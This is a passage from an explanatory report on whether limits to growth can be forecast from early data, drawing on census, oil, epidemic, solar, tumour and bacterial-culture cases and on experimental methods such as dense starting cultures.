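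The best forecasts for the breast tumours came from a model without a ceiling, in which growth is exponential at first and then linear, as in the light-limited bacterial cultures. Its average success rate was 84%, about 20 percentage points above the next best. Every breast tumour was already in the linear phase when measurements began, so a nearly straight line was enough to forecast its growth. The lung tumours were less predictable, and no model reached a 70% success rate when forecasting more than a day ahead.

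Two other models with three constants forecast the lung tumours about as well as the simpler ones, even though the data did not determine their constants precisely, so flexibility alone does not explain the poor forecasts. Benzekry and colleagues point out that over a limited period, different sets of constants can produce the same growth curve and therefore the same forecast. A model can thus forecast the next few days well without estimating the ceiling correctly.

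Using data from other tumours improved the forecasts far more than changing the model did. Benzekry and colleagues repeatedly split the 20 mice with lung tumours into two groups of ten. They used the complete growth curves of one group to form a prior for the model's constants, then forecast each tumour in the other group from three readings. For a power-law model, in which growth slows steadily without reaching a ceiling, the success rate for forecasting the whole remaining curve rose from 14.9% to 62.7%.

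This prior came from measurements of comparable cases, unlike the one in the 500 trials. It worked so well partly because the tumours were very similar, and Benzekry and colleagues expect less benefit for human patients, who vary more. When something is growing for the first time, there are no completed curves from which to build such a prior.

### What early fits estimate well

The growth rate is easier to estimate from early data than the ceiling is. A reader of Cook's post repeated the exercise with a loose prior and 10,000 readings from the start of the curve up to 12% of the ceiling. The 90% interval for the growth rate was 0.91 to 1.01, close to the true value of 1, but the ceiling remained poorly determined.

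Epidemiologists use an epidemic's early growth rate to estimate how many people each infected person goes on to infect. In *Estimating Initial Epidemic Growth Rates*, Ma, Dushoff and colleagues (2013) tested how well simple curves recover this rate from simulated epidemics in a population of one million. Cases initially grew by about 12% a day, doubling in just under six days. Ma and colleagues fitted exponential, logistic and Richards curves to the daily cases, extending the data a little further each time.

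The exponential estimates of the initial growth rate soon became too low, because the slowdown pulled down the fitted rate. The logistic and Richards estimates stayed close to the true rate until the epidemic peaked. The data came from neither model, but both have a term that can account for the slowdown while leaving the estimated initial rate nearly unchanged. An S-curve can therefore be useful for estimating the initial rate before the peak, even if its estimate of the ceiling is unreliable.

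The margins of error were less reliable than the estimates. In 1,000 simulations with every case reported, the 95% confidence intervals from all the models contained the true growth rate much less than 95% of the time. The fitting method assumes that all random variation comes from reporting, but in a real or simulated epidemic, chance also affects who infects whom, and an early run of infections raises case counts for weeks. When only 2% of cases were reported, most of the random variation did come from reporting, and the Richards curve's intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time for data ending near the peak.

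Using simulated deaths, Ma and colleagues found that fitting the running total instead of the daily numbers made the intervals much less reliable. Each cumulative point includes all the earlier deaths, so a chance excess in the first week also raises every later point. The fitting method treats these points as independent, and so greatly overstates how much information they contain.

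## How have forecasts of continued or ending growth turned out?

Forecasters outside AI have been wrong in both directions. Some fitted ceilings that the quantity later passed, and others extended growth that was about to slow. A wrong curve can also look right for a long time, as with two well-known population forecasts that stayed close to the counts for 20 years or more before they failed.

### Two population curves

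Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the 13 US censuses from 1790 to 1910. In its final notation the equation was

y = 197.27/(1 + 67.32e^(-0.0313t))

where y is the population in millions and t is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling is therefore about 197 million. The inflection point comes in 1914, only four years after the last census in the fit, which is where early fits tend to put it.

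In passages that Shulman (1997) reprints in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, Pearl and Reed reasoned that a limited area can support only so many people. They therefore made a ceiling the first condition that any adequate equation must meet, rather than finding it in the census data. They also warned that fitting a curve cannot by itself demonstrate the law behind the growth.

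The forecasts were fairly accurate at first. In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) reported errors of 1.6% for 1920, 0.3% for 1930 and 3.7% for 1940. They then fitted a second curve to data that included the three new counts. The table compares both curves with the census figures in *U.S. Population Data*, in millions.

| Year | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 | Census count |
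|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 106.1 | 105.7 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 166.3 | 226.5 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | |

Refitting the curve with thirty more years of data lowered its ceiling to 184 million and made the later forecasts worse. Both curves fitted all 16 censuses closely, and Pearl and colleagues declined to say which would forecast the 1950 population better. The 1950 count was higher than both forecasts. By 1970 the population had passed both ceilings, and in 2000 it was about 50% above the original forecast. In *U.S. Population Data*, a logistic curve refitted to the censuses up to 2000 has a ceiling of about 443 million.

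The population grew by 7% in the 1930s, 15% in the 1940s and more than 18% in the 1950s. In a 1925 address that Shulman also reprints, the statistician Udny Yule had pointed out that a population whose percentage growth keeps rising cannot be following a simple logistic curve. Pearl and colleagues had always said that their curve would hold only while the conditions of growth stayed much the same, and that they would fit a new one if conditions changed. This proviso made the theory hard to refute, and it meant that a planner in 1920 could rely on the ceiling only by assuming that conditions would not change for decades.

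Pearl applied the same method to world population. Time's *Flattened Population* reported his logistic curve when there were about 2.1 billion people. The curve levelled off at 2.6 billion some 160 years later, but world population passed that figure in the early 1950s.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, made the opposite error. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster instead of slower. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

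y = 179/(2026.87 - t)^0.99

where y is in billions and t is the calendar year. The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. Their margin of error for the date was 5.5 years.

On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time remaining. The relative growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, which gives 1.5% a year in 1960 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1994. But Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that world population in 1994 was still ahead of the curve. It had grown faster than the formula predicted in the years after 1960, and that lead took decades to disappear. Judged by population size alone, the forecast still seemed to be doing well some 30 years after the relative growth rate began to fall.

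The gap became visible around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*, and 2026 began with a little over eight billion people alive. The same page says a curve with the date moved to about 2100 and a slightly different exponent also fits reasonably well, so the forecast's margin of 5.5 years was too narrow. Von Foerster and his co-authors had been reassured by how the estimate converged, calculating that Charlemagne could have forecast the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But convergence only showed that growth had followed the curve so far. Yakovenko refitted the data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* and found that growth entered this pattern only around 1700, with an extrapolated date of 2030.

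The curve had to fail before 2026 because no population can become infinite, but the fit contained no information about when. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" acknowledged that the trend could not continue and used the forecast to argue for cutting the birth rate by about half.

### Oil with and without a reserve estimate

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000, as Sandberg and colleagues recount. He drew bell-shaped curves of yearly production and made the area under each one match a separate estimate of all the oil that producers would ever recover, so the dates did not come from the production trend alone. For the United States he used totals of 150 and 200 billion barrels, which gave peaks around 1965 and 1970. Because a third more oil delayed the peak by only about five years, even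 a rough estimate of the total gave a useful date.

US oil production did peak in 1970, and it stayed below that level until 2018. It then passed the old peak because companies had learned to extract oil from shale. Hubbert had estimated the total that producers could recover with the methods he knew.

Later forecasters often estimated the recoverable total from production data. They divided each year's production by all production to date, which gives the relative growth rate of cumulative production, and plotted this rate against cumulative production. If cumulative production follows a logistic curve, the points lie on a falling straight line that reaches zero at the recoverable total. The total is then a result of the fit rather than an input, but the estimate is reliable only if the logistic assumption holds. The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes used this method to forecast that world oil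 production would peak in late 2005.

In 1998 Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, who had both worked in the oil industry, expected world production of conventional oil to start falling before 2010. Sandberg and colleagues plot many such forecasts by the year they were made, and find that forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while world production kept rising. They point out that the forecasters had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a limit, since oil is finite. They also note that not all the forecasts were direct S-curve fits, so the record is only partial evidence against curve fitting. Some forecasters were also counting only conventional oil, and shale supplied much of the later growth.

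### Epidemics that slow without peaking

Governments had an urgent reason to forecast turning points in the spring of 2020. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, examined whether anyone could have done so for the first COVID-19 wave in Spain. In their model, people who can still catch the disease enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a rate p, because they have essential jobs or break the rules. If β is the rate at which infected people infect others, and r + μ the rate at which they recover or die, the relative growth rate of active cases starts at

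β - (r + μ)

and falls during the lockdown towards

βp/(p + q) - (r + μ)

If the second value is negative, cases peak and decline. If it is positive, growth slows for a while and then becomes exponential again at a lower rate, until the disease runs out of people to infect. The curve of cases bends downward either way, so the bend does not show that the lockdown will succeed.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish cases from 1 to 29 March, using the school closures of 11 March as the start of confinement. The model matched the data well, but plausible futures ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth, and it gave only a 26% chance that confinement would produce a peak. Cases peaked around 18 April. The estimate assumed the earlier measures, but the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak doesn't prove the 26% wrong.

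To find out whether better data would have helped, Castro and colleagues also generated error-free case counts from the model, using constants typical of the Spanish fit. The possible futures still spread out widely, because growth early in the lockdown is similar whether or not the epidemic will peak. With the constants they used, cases grow by 40% a day before the lockdown and eventually by 2.2% a day, so the relative growth rate falls by about 95% without the epidemic peaking. In that simulation 0.7% of confined people leave confinement each day. If the figure were 0.3%, cases would eventually peak, but 18 days into the lockdown they would still be growing by 12.4% a day, compared with 13.2% in the simulation. Exact data could in principle distinguish the two, but the fitting method allowed for errors of unknown size, as any method for real data must.

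Even with data up to three weeks after the peak, estimates of when Spain would fall below 1,000 active cases ranged over about three months. Castro and colleagues conclude that forecasters can justify giving only the probabilities of different outcomes.

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, chose a curve that always turns down. Aravkin (2020), one of its modellers, explains that the main formula made daily deaths in each place follow a symmetrical bell curve. The data and the timing of social distancing could change the curve's height, width and peak date, but deaths always had to fall as fast as they had risen. According to Quartz, if deaths took a month to reach their peak, the model had them take about a month to come down. When IHME published its first forecasts, Wuhan was the only place in its data where the wave had ended.

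The projected death toll for the United States changed quickly:

| Date of projection (2020) | Projected US deaths | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | about 81,000 (range 38,000 to 162,000) | August |
| 9 April | about 60,400 | start of August |
| 20 May | 143,357 (range 115,378 to 207,364) | August |

The April figure comes from Live Science's *Why a highly-cited coronavirus model now projects thousands fewer US deaths*. The other two come from IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020), which explains that on 4 May the institute combined its curve fit with a model of how the disease spreads. The actual death toll by the end of May was 107,000, according to Schroeder's *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021).

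Schroeder argues that this does not show the model failed. Its website described the figures as projections "assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and much of the country never introduced such measures. On this reading, the model estimated what would happen under a strict lockdown, and the public mistook that estimate for a forecast. Schroeder concedes that IHME's director himself called it a forecast.

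The early end of distancing explains only part of the error. IHME gave it as the main reason for the increase, but also reported that peaks in various places were flatter and longer than expected. Aravkin also found that many peaks were lopsided or wider than a bell curve, and the team began adding several staggered bell curves together to follow them. The lockdown assumption also cannot easily explain errors in forecasts made one day ahead. In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) compared IHME's next-day forecasts with the deaths each state reported. Between 30 March and 2 April, 51% to 76% of states fell outside the model's 95% intervals, when about 5% should have. On 30 March more states fell below their interval than above it, but the next day most of the misses were above. Revised versions in April captured far more states, but Marchant and colleagues attribute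 this to much wider intervals, since the central forecasts had not improved.

Some forecasts for the whole world were further off. Sandberg and colleagues cite a paper from July 2020 that predicted a peak in late October and 14.12 million infections in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. S-curves fitted in retrospect to the Chinese outbreaks had worked well.

### Solar projections that kept levelling off

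For years, the main scenario in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly solar installations staying roughly flat. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by Auke Hoekstra of Eindhoven University of Technology that compares successive editions with actual installations. Each edition's projection started from the latest, higher figure and then stayed almost flat. In early 2016 the agency projected additions of 50 gigawatts a year, followed by levelling and decline, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). By 2024 the world was adding more than 400 gigawatts a year.

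These projections came from a model of the energy system and assumed a particular set of government policies; they were not S-curves fitted to solar data. Constant yearly installations would have made total capacity grow linearly at once. Past installations showed no sign of such a change, and a curve fitted to them might well have had no ceiling. The case therefore provides little evidence about curve fitting, but it shows that forecasters can expect a slowdown too early without fitting a curve.

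pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports on a study of every World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022, which found that even the most ambitious scenarios greatly underestimated solar growth. The IEA's scenarios are conditional too, so faster growth could mean that governments did more than a scenario assumed, but assuming stronger policies did not remove the error. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the IEA also raised its short-term forecast of renewable additions for 2021 by nearly 40% within a year, partly because the pandemic had done less damage than it expected.

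### Which forecasts people remember

Writers usually choose such cases to make a point. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* offers a "Hall Of Fame" of trends that forecasters expected to level off too soon. It includes the solar projections, United Nations projections for countries whose birth rates kept falling, and a forecast of AI capabilities by a team from Wharton. These examples show that the mistake happens but not how often, because a forecast that correctly predicted levelling would not have been included. Examples chosen to argue the other side, such as processor frequencies and the 1960 population curve, would have the same problem.

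Selection can also bias a list that its compiler tried to make complete. If world oil production is still growing, every forecast that it would peak by a date now past is wrong. Any correct forecast gives a future date, so nobody can score it yet. The same is true of any trend that people choose because it is still going. If they choose trends that have ended, every forecast of growth beyond that point is wrong instead. Either choice produces a lopsided record, even if the forecasters were unbiased.

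A fairer test includes all of an organisation's forecasts, whether or not they proved accurate. The study of the *World Energy Outlook* comes close. According to pv magazine, it found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate over three decades, while those for solar were far too low. This difference in accuracy is not surprising, since total demand changes slowly, while solar started small and grew fast. Anyone judging the agency by Hoekstra's chart alone would underrate its forecasting. But the study covers only one forecaster and tests scenarios instead of fitted curves. Marchant and colleagues also scored IHME's forecasts for every state it covered, but over only a few weeks of one epidemic.

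Some forecasts succeeded. Pearl and Reed's curve stayed within 2% of the census for 20 years, but its ceiling was wrong, so it is better evidence for short-range forecasting than for finding limits. Hubbert's date for the US oil peak is a better example of foreseeing a limit, since he published it 14 years ahead and production then stayed below the peak for over 40 years. He relied on an estimate of recoverable oil that did not come from the production curve. One success cannot show that this approach usually works, and his world forecast, which used the same approach, failed. To measure how often each method works, researchers would have to collect forecasts as they are made, including forecasts of trends that nobody later finds interesting.

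## What must a model contain to show a limit before growth slows?

A forecaster can see a limit before growth slows if the model includes the resource that growth depends on and a separate figure for how much of it there is. Hubbert forecast the US oil peak this way, using a rough estimate of the recoverable oil. The figure is more precise for a bacterial culture, because the experimenter weighs out the food at the start.

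### Bacteria on a fixed supply of sugar

Monod (1949), in *The Growth of Bacterial Cultures*, describes two regularities that together make such a forecast possible. The relative growth rate rises with the sugar concentration, S, towards a maximum, r, and reaches half of that maximum when S equals a constant, K. The total growth is proportional to the initial amount of sugar, so each gram of sugar produces a fixed mass of cells, g, called the yield. With y for the mass of cells per litre, the equations are

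y' = ry × S/(K + S)

S' = -y'/g

While S is many times larger than K, the fraction S/(K + S) is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. But every new cell uses up sugar, so y + gS stays the same throughout. When the sugar is gone, the culture has reached its ceiling:

L = y(0) + gS(0)

The yield can stay nearly constant as the food supply increases. Monod cites Van Niel's measurements of purple bacteria living on acetate, in which the yield stayed between 0.35 and 0.37 grams of cells per gram of acetate when the amount of acetate was increased sixfold.

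For the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* on glucose, Monod's curve has a K of about 4 milligrams per litre and a maximum growth rate of 1.35 doublings an hour. Suppose a culture starts with 100 times K, or 0.4 grams of glucose per litre, and 0.1 milligrams of cells per litre. If each gram of glucose makes half a gram of cells, the culture can reach at most about 0.2 grams of cells per litre. At 45 minutes per doubling, it will reach that limit in about 11 doublings, or a little over eight hours. The forecaster can work this out in the first hour, using the early readings only for the doubling time.

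| Share of sugar used | Relative growth rate, as a share of its initial value | The same on a logistic curve | Time until 99% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.7% | 75% | 92 minutes |
| 50% | 99% | 50% | 47 minutes |
| 75% | 97% | 25% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 92% | 10% | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 50% | 1% | 0 |

When half the sugar is gone, growth has slowed by only 1%, but one doubling remains. When 90% is gone, growth has slowed by 8%, and the culture is about a sixth of a doubling time from the end of growth. Absolute growth peaks at 91% of the ceiling, so an observer who waits for the inflection point gets about seven minutes' notice. Monod wrote that the slowing phase is often "so short as to be imperceptible".

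In many cultures, growth stops even more abruptly. *Nutrient-Limited Operational Strategies for the Microbial Production of Biochemicals* (Rajpurohit and Eiteman, 2022) notes that K can be a thousand times lower than a typical initial concentration. At that ratio, growth has slowed by only 0.1% when half the sugar is gone and by 0.9% when 90% is gone.

K is also hard to estimate because this phase is so short. *Dynamic Modeling of Carnobacterium maltaromaticum CNCM I-3298 Growth and Metabolite Production* fixes such constants at a typical value because very few readings fall in the period of scarcity. *Advancing hybrid modeling of Saccharomyces cerevisiae fermentation with mixed carbon sources* reports the same lack of information. But the forecast barely depends on K. If K were twice as high and early growth the same, the *E. coli* culture would reach 99% of its ceiling about three minutes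 later. The amount of sugar matters more, because an extra 10% would raise the ceiling by 10%, although it would delay the end of growth by only about six minutes.

Monod's equations include the logistic curve as a special case. If the sugar starts far below K, the growth rate is nearly proportional to S, which falls linearly as the population grows. The same bacteria can therefore slow down steadily from the start or grow at nearly full speed until the sugar is almost gone, depending on how much they begin with.

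*A brief history of bacterial growth physiology* (Schaechter, 2015) reports that some microbiologists had believed growth inevitably followed the S-shaped curve of the logistic equation, while others thought a "biological space" limited the final crop. Monod connected both the speed of growth and the final crop to the food supply, which an experimenter can measure and change.

The forecast for the culture depends on five things:

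- a variable for the limiting factor;
- a law that links this factor to growth and holds outside the range observed so far;
- an independent value for the amount available;
- knowledge of which factor will run short first;
- an allowance for substitutes.

The logistic equation has no variable for the sugar. If someone adds more sugar halfway through, a logistic forecast goes wrong, and the forecaster must wait for new data to fit a new ceiling. In Monod's equations, the added sugar raises S, and the equations immediately give the new ceiling. How the sugar is supplied also matters, as it did for light in the light-limited cultures. Rajpurohit and Eiteman describe cultures that receive their limiting nutrient gradually, and a model that includes the nutrient can represent any such feeding schedule with the same growth law.

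### A law that holds beyond the data

While the *E. coli* culture uses the first half of its sugar, S falls from 100K to 50K and the growth rate changes by 1%. A forecaster can learn almost nothing from these readings about how the cells will grow when S is close to K, and so has to take the law from other experiments.

Monod acknowledged that several formulas could fit his measurements, and chose one partly for convenience. Yamagishi and Hatakeyama (2025), in *Global constraint principle for microbial growth laws*, point out that later measurements do not support the exact form of Monod's formula. They assume that cells allocate their internal resources to grow as fast as possible, and prove a weaker law that growth never falls when more of a nutrient is available and that each further unit adds no more growth than the one before.

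Even under this weaker law, if the yield is constant, a culture that has used half its sugar keeps at least half its initial relative growth rate, and one that has used 90% keeps at least a tenth. Growth on a fixed stock can therefore slow later than a logistic curve with the same ceiling, but not earlier.

A forecaster who assumes logistic growth will then tend to overestimate the ceiling, even with perfect data. If the forecaster measured the 1% slowdown in the *E. coli* culture exactly and extended it in a straight line, the estimated ceiling would be about 50 times the true one. Noise often makes early fits underestimate the ceiling, so an analyst cannot tell from the fit alone which error is larger.

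The yield also may not hold outside the observed range, because cells change their composition when a nutrient becomes scarce. Rajpurohit and Eiteman report that *E. coli* contains about 200 micrograms of iron per gram of cells when iron is plentiful, but only about 8 when iron limits growth. A forecaster who divided the iron supply by the iron content of well-supplied cells would put the ceiling 20 to 25 times too low.

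For nitrogen the difference is much smaller. A gram of nitrogen supports 7.8 to 7.9 grams of cells when glucose limits growth and 8.8 to 9.8 grams when nitrogen does, so the forecast ceiling would be roughly 10 to 20% too low. Growth may also continue after a nutrient has run out. In one set of yeast cultures, the total mass rose by another 7% after the nitrogen was gone, largely because the cells stored carbohydrates.

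### An independent value for the amount

A model can include the resource that limits growth and still leave the limit unknown. Browning and Simpson studied this problem in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022), using simulated data on tumour spheroids, which are balls of cancer cells grown in the laboratory. They generated the data from a model by Greenspan, in which a nutrient such as oxygen seeps in from the spheroid's surface.

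While the ball is small, all its cells get enough of the nutrient to divide. As it grows, cells in the centre stop dividing and later die. The ball reaches its maximum size when the loss of dead material balances growth in the outer layer. One of the model's four constants is the initial growth rate. The other three determine when central cells stop dividing, when they start to die and how quickly the dead material disappears.

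Browning and Simpson simulated 22 readings of a ball of cells' radius over the first five days, each with an error of 2 micrometres. The readings determined the growth rate well but barely constrained the model's other three constants. With the constants used in the simulation, growth is exactly exponential until the radius reaches 120 micrometres, when cells at the centre stop dividing. A ball that starts with a radius of 10 micrometres reaches only about 53 after five days, while its maximum is about 320. The other three constants had not yet begun to affect its size, so more accurate readings over the same five days could not have determined their values.

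This is another case of a damping function that is flat at first. The forecaster knows the process and has the correct equations, but still cannot calculate the ceiling from early growth.

Measurements over 21 days determined the maximum size but not the individual constants, because different combinations of constants lead to nearly the same final radius. Browning and Simpson show that a researcher could separate the constants by also measuring the dead core at the end. That measurement would explain the limit after growth had reached it. To forecast the limit, the researcher would need values for the constants, or for the nutrient supply and consumption that determine them, from another source.

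Some of the model's constants affect the maximum radius more than others. If the radius at which cells start to die were 1% larger, with the other constants unchanged, the maximum radius would also be about 1% larger, so an independent estimate that was 10% off would put the maximum off by about 10%. Increasing the rate at which dead material disappears by 1%, relative to the growth rate, would reduce the maximum radius by only about 0.3%, so a rougher estimate of that rate would do.

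### Which factor runs short first

The forecast for the sugar culture assumes that everything else the bacteria need will last at least as long as the sugar. Liebig's law of the minimum, which the chemist Justus von Liebig popularised for crops, states that growth depends on whichever resource is scarcest relative to need. Adding more of the others makes no difference. If sugar and nitrogen are both essential, the ceiling is approximately

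L = min(gS(0), hN(0))

where N(0) is the initial amount of nitrogen and h is the mass of cells that each gram of nitrogen supports.

In the *E. coli* example, the sugar can support 0.2 grams of cells per litre. Suppose the flask contains only 10 milligrams of nitrogen per litre, and each gram of nitrogen supports 9 grams of cells. Nitrogen then limits the cells to 0.09 grams per litre, less than half the forecast. Growth ends about 50 minutes earlier than predicted, and measuring the sugar more accurately would not reveal the mistake.

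Monod considered the final crop impossible to interpret when the limiting factor is unknown, because waste products or acidity can stop growth even while food remains. In one case he cites, bacteria that needed the drug streptomycin grew linearly for more than four hours without it. He thought they had stopped making an essential enzyme, so the existing supply held the whole culture to a constant growth rate. Measuring only the food in the flask would not have revealed this limit.

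The limiting factor can also change with the growth rate, even when the mix of nutrients stays the same. In a chemostat, a vessel where fresh food flows in as fast as the culture flows out, the operator can set the growth rate. Rajpurohit and Eiteman describe a fixed nutrient mix in which carbon limited slow growth, nitrogen limited fast growth, and both limited growth at rates in between.

Such overlaps make Liebig's law an approximation. *Non-Redfield, nutrient synergy and flexible internal elemental stoichiometry in a marine bacterium* compared the law with experiments that varied ammonium and phosphate. The law matched the results only when ammonium was scarce enough to limit growth strongly. At higher concentrations, the bacteria mostly grew faster and produced more cells than the law predicted.

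Modellers combine the effects of nutrients in different ways. *Multistability and regime shifts in microbial communities* uses the lower of two growth rates, following Liebig's law, while *Dynamic Energy Budget model for E. coli growth* describes a common alternative that multiplies two Monod fractions. If carbon and nitrogen are each at ten times their K, taking the lower fraction gives 91% of maximum growth and multiplying them gives 83%. Both methods give the same ceiling if yields are fixed, so the choice mainly affects how fast the culture approaches it. The marine bacterium shows that yields can vary too.

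Yamagishi and Hatakeyama offer a more gradual version of Liebig's law. As cells receive more of one nutrient, other constraints begin to limit growth one after another, and each reduces the benefit of adding more. In their simulations of *E. coli*, reducing the oxygen or nitrogen supply lowered growth where sugar was plentiful but had no effect where sugar was very scarce. Experiments with scarce sugar would therefore not reveal that nitrogen would soon limit growth in a richer culture.

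### Substitutes and stacked S-curves

A forecast can identify the right limiting factor and still fail if a substitute replaces it. Monod grew *E. coli* on mixtures of glucose and sorbitol. The bacteria used up the glucose first, and growth nearly stopped. They then produced the enzyme needed to use sorbitol and resumed exponential growth. The amount of growth in each stage was proportional to the amount of the corresponding sugar.

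In one of the flasks, glucose made up only a quarter of the mixture. A model that included only glucose would have forecast the first plateau correctly but missed the second stage, which had three times as much sugar available. An S-curve fitted at the plateau would also have missed the second stage, because the data up to that point looked like a complete curve.

*Mono- and Polyauxic Growth Kinetics* (Mockaitis, 2026) models bacterial growth that occurs in stages as a sum of S-curves, one for each stage, and warns that fitting a single curve can give misleading constants. It chooses the number of stages using statistical criteria that penalise unnecessary ones. This method can reveal stages already in the data, but predicting the number and size of future stages requires knowing what else the bacteria can eat.

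Technologies can replace one another in a similar way. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as the product of three or four types of engine, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each type until it approached its limits, then replaced it with a better one. By this account, the last type was the ramjet, which reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. There was too little economic and political will to develop a successor.

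An engineer with a good model of propellers could therefore have calculated their limit correctly and still greatly underestimated how fast aircraft would fly. If new technologies arrive regularly and each raises the ceiling by a similar factor, the whole record can look exponential even though each technology follows an S-curve. A forecast from a curve fitted to that record then depends on new technologies continuing to arrive, and past speeds cannot show whether the next one will.

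*Astral Codex Ten* argues that a smart engineer could have determined the ramjet's limit and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for its successor. The first task seems easier, because engineers can test an existing engine and calculate its limits. Predicting successors such as shale oil and multi-core processors means judging future inventions, costs and budgets.

A forecaster can allow for this by separately estimating the ceiling of the present technology and the chance that something replaces it before growth stops. Combining the two estimates usually gives a much wider range than the first alone, because the successor's ceiling is also unknown. The first estimate is still useful on its own because it shows roughly when a successor would have to be ready for growth to continue without a pause.

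### Epidemics with a known population

In an epidemic model, the number of people infected cannot exceed the population. The actual limit may be much lower, and it depends on constants that early case counts do not determine.

In the simplest model, people mix at random, nobody is immune at first, and recovered people stay immune. R0 is the number of people whom each infected person infects at the start. If cases grow at a relative rate of r per day and people stay infectious for D days on average, then

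R0 = 1 + rD

Suppose r is 0.10 per day. If people are infectious for five days, R0 is 1.5 and the disease eventually infects about 58% of the population. If they are infectious for ten days, R0 is 2 and it infects about 80%. Early cases grow exponentially at the same rate either way, so a forecaster has to learn the length of the infectious period from patients rather than from the case curve.

Sandberg and colleagues give the related formula for herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for cases to start falling. In a population of P people, this happens after about P(1 - 1/R0) infections, which is a third of the population if R0 is 1.5 and half if R0 is 2. Infections continue while cases decline, so the final totals are higher. Sandberg and colleagues note that the formula assumes random mixing and that estimates of R0 for a new disease are most uncertain early on, when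 a forecast would be most useful.

They also simulated an epidemic in a population with two groups, one containing 10% of the people and the other 90%. In one version, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group were immune, and infected people in both groups became infectious after one day. In the other, immunity levels differed from the first version, and infected people in the large group took ten days to become infectious. Total cases followed the same curve in both versions for 18 days, then diverged sharply.

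Any forecast from the first 18 days of cases should therefore have been the same for both epidemics, despite their very different outcomes. To tell the epidemics apart, the forecaster would have needed to know the immunity and incubation period of each of the two groups, as well as its size. Blood tests and tracing who infected whom, for example, could have provided the immunity and incubation periods.

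Epidemics pose a difficulty that the sugar culture does not, because people change their behaviour in response. They may avoid one another as cases rise, and governments may close schools and businesses, so R0 no longer describes how fast the disease is spreading. This can reduce the final number of infections well below the level the model gave at the start. An alarming forecast may itself cause the change by persuading people to stay at home. Sandberg and colleagues would call that a success, since forecasts are meant to improve decisions, but nobody can then check directly whether the original ceiling was right.

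## Which measurements can locate a limit early?

Forecasters often do not know which resource will run short, or how much of it there is. Other measurements can then provide some of the information missing from a single growth record. An experimenter can start the process at different sizes, choose when to measure or disturb it, study its random fluctuations, or compare its output with the effort that produced it.

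### Starting close to the ceiling

A growth record shows the damping function only at sizes the quantity has already passed. In a laboratory, an experimenter can start a culture at a much larger size and measure its growth rate at that size.

Standard tests of how fast cells multiply begin with a sparse layer of cells and last a day or less. *Optimal quantification of contact inhibition in cell populations* (Warne, Baker and Simpson, 2017) examined such a test on prostate cancer cells, which grew from about 15% of their presumed ceiling to about 39% in 24 hours. The counts gave a good estimate of the growth rate, but curves with ceilings 20% higher or lower also fitted them. In tests shorter than 12 hours, even taking 16 readings instead of one was not enough to locate the ceiling, and running the test for longer helped more than adding readings.

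The uncertainty formula from Warne and colleagues can be used to estimate the benefit of starting with a dense culture, though they did not test this. Suppose the experimenter knows the growth rate and the starting size exactly, and takes one reading after one initial doubling time. If the culture starts at a fraction f of its ceiling, each 1% of error in the reading produces an error of about (1 + 1/f)% in the estimated ceiling.

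| Starting size, as a share of the ceiling | Error in the estimated ceiling from a 1% error in the reading |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 100% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 3% |

An experimenter can bracket an unknown ceiling by starting cultures at widely different densities. Those below the ceiling grow and those above it shrink, so the ceiling lies in between. But the starting densities must be known accurately. When Warne and colleagues allowed for an error of about a third in the thin culture's starting density, the range of possible ceilings was still very wide after 48 hours, when the culture had reached about 69% of its ceiling.

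In *Inoculum-density dependent growth reveals inherent cooperative effects and stochasticity*, Enrico Bena, Del Giudice and colleagues (2017) grew 145 cultures of one type of cancer cell in the same medium, from starting densities that differed by a factor of up to about 10,000, and counted the cells until growth stopped. All the cultures reached the same ceiling, whatever their starting density. Among the densest cultures, the growth rate fell linearly as the starting density approached the ceiling.

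The thinner cultures would have misled a forecaster. Growth was fastest at intermediate densities, apparently because the cells helped one another to multiply. Enrico Bena and colleagues describe this by multiplying the logistic equation by (y/L)^a, where the exponent a is close to 1. When a = 1, the relative growth rate rises until the culture reaches half its ceiling. A record that ended before then would show only a rising relative growth rate, and no logistic curve with a ceiling would fit it.

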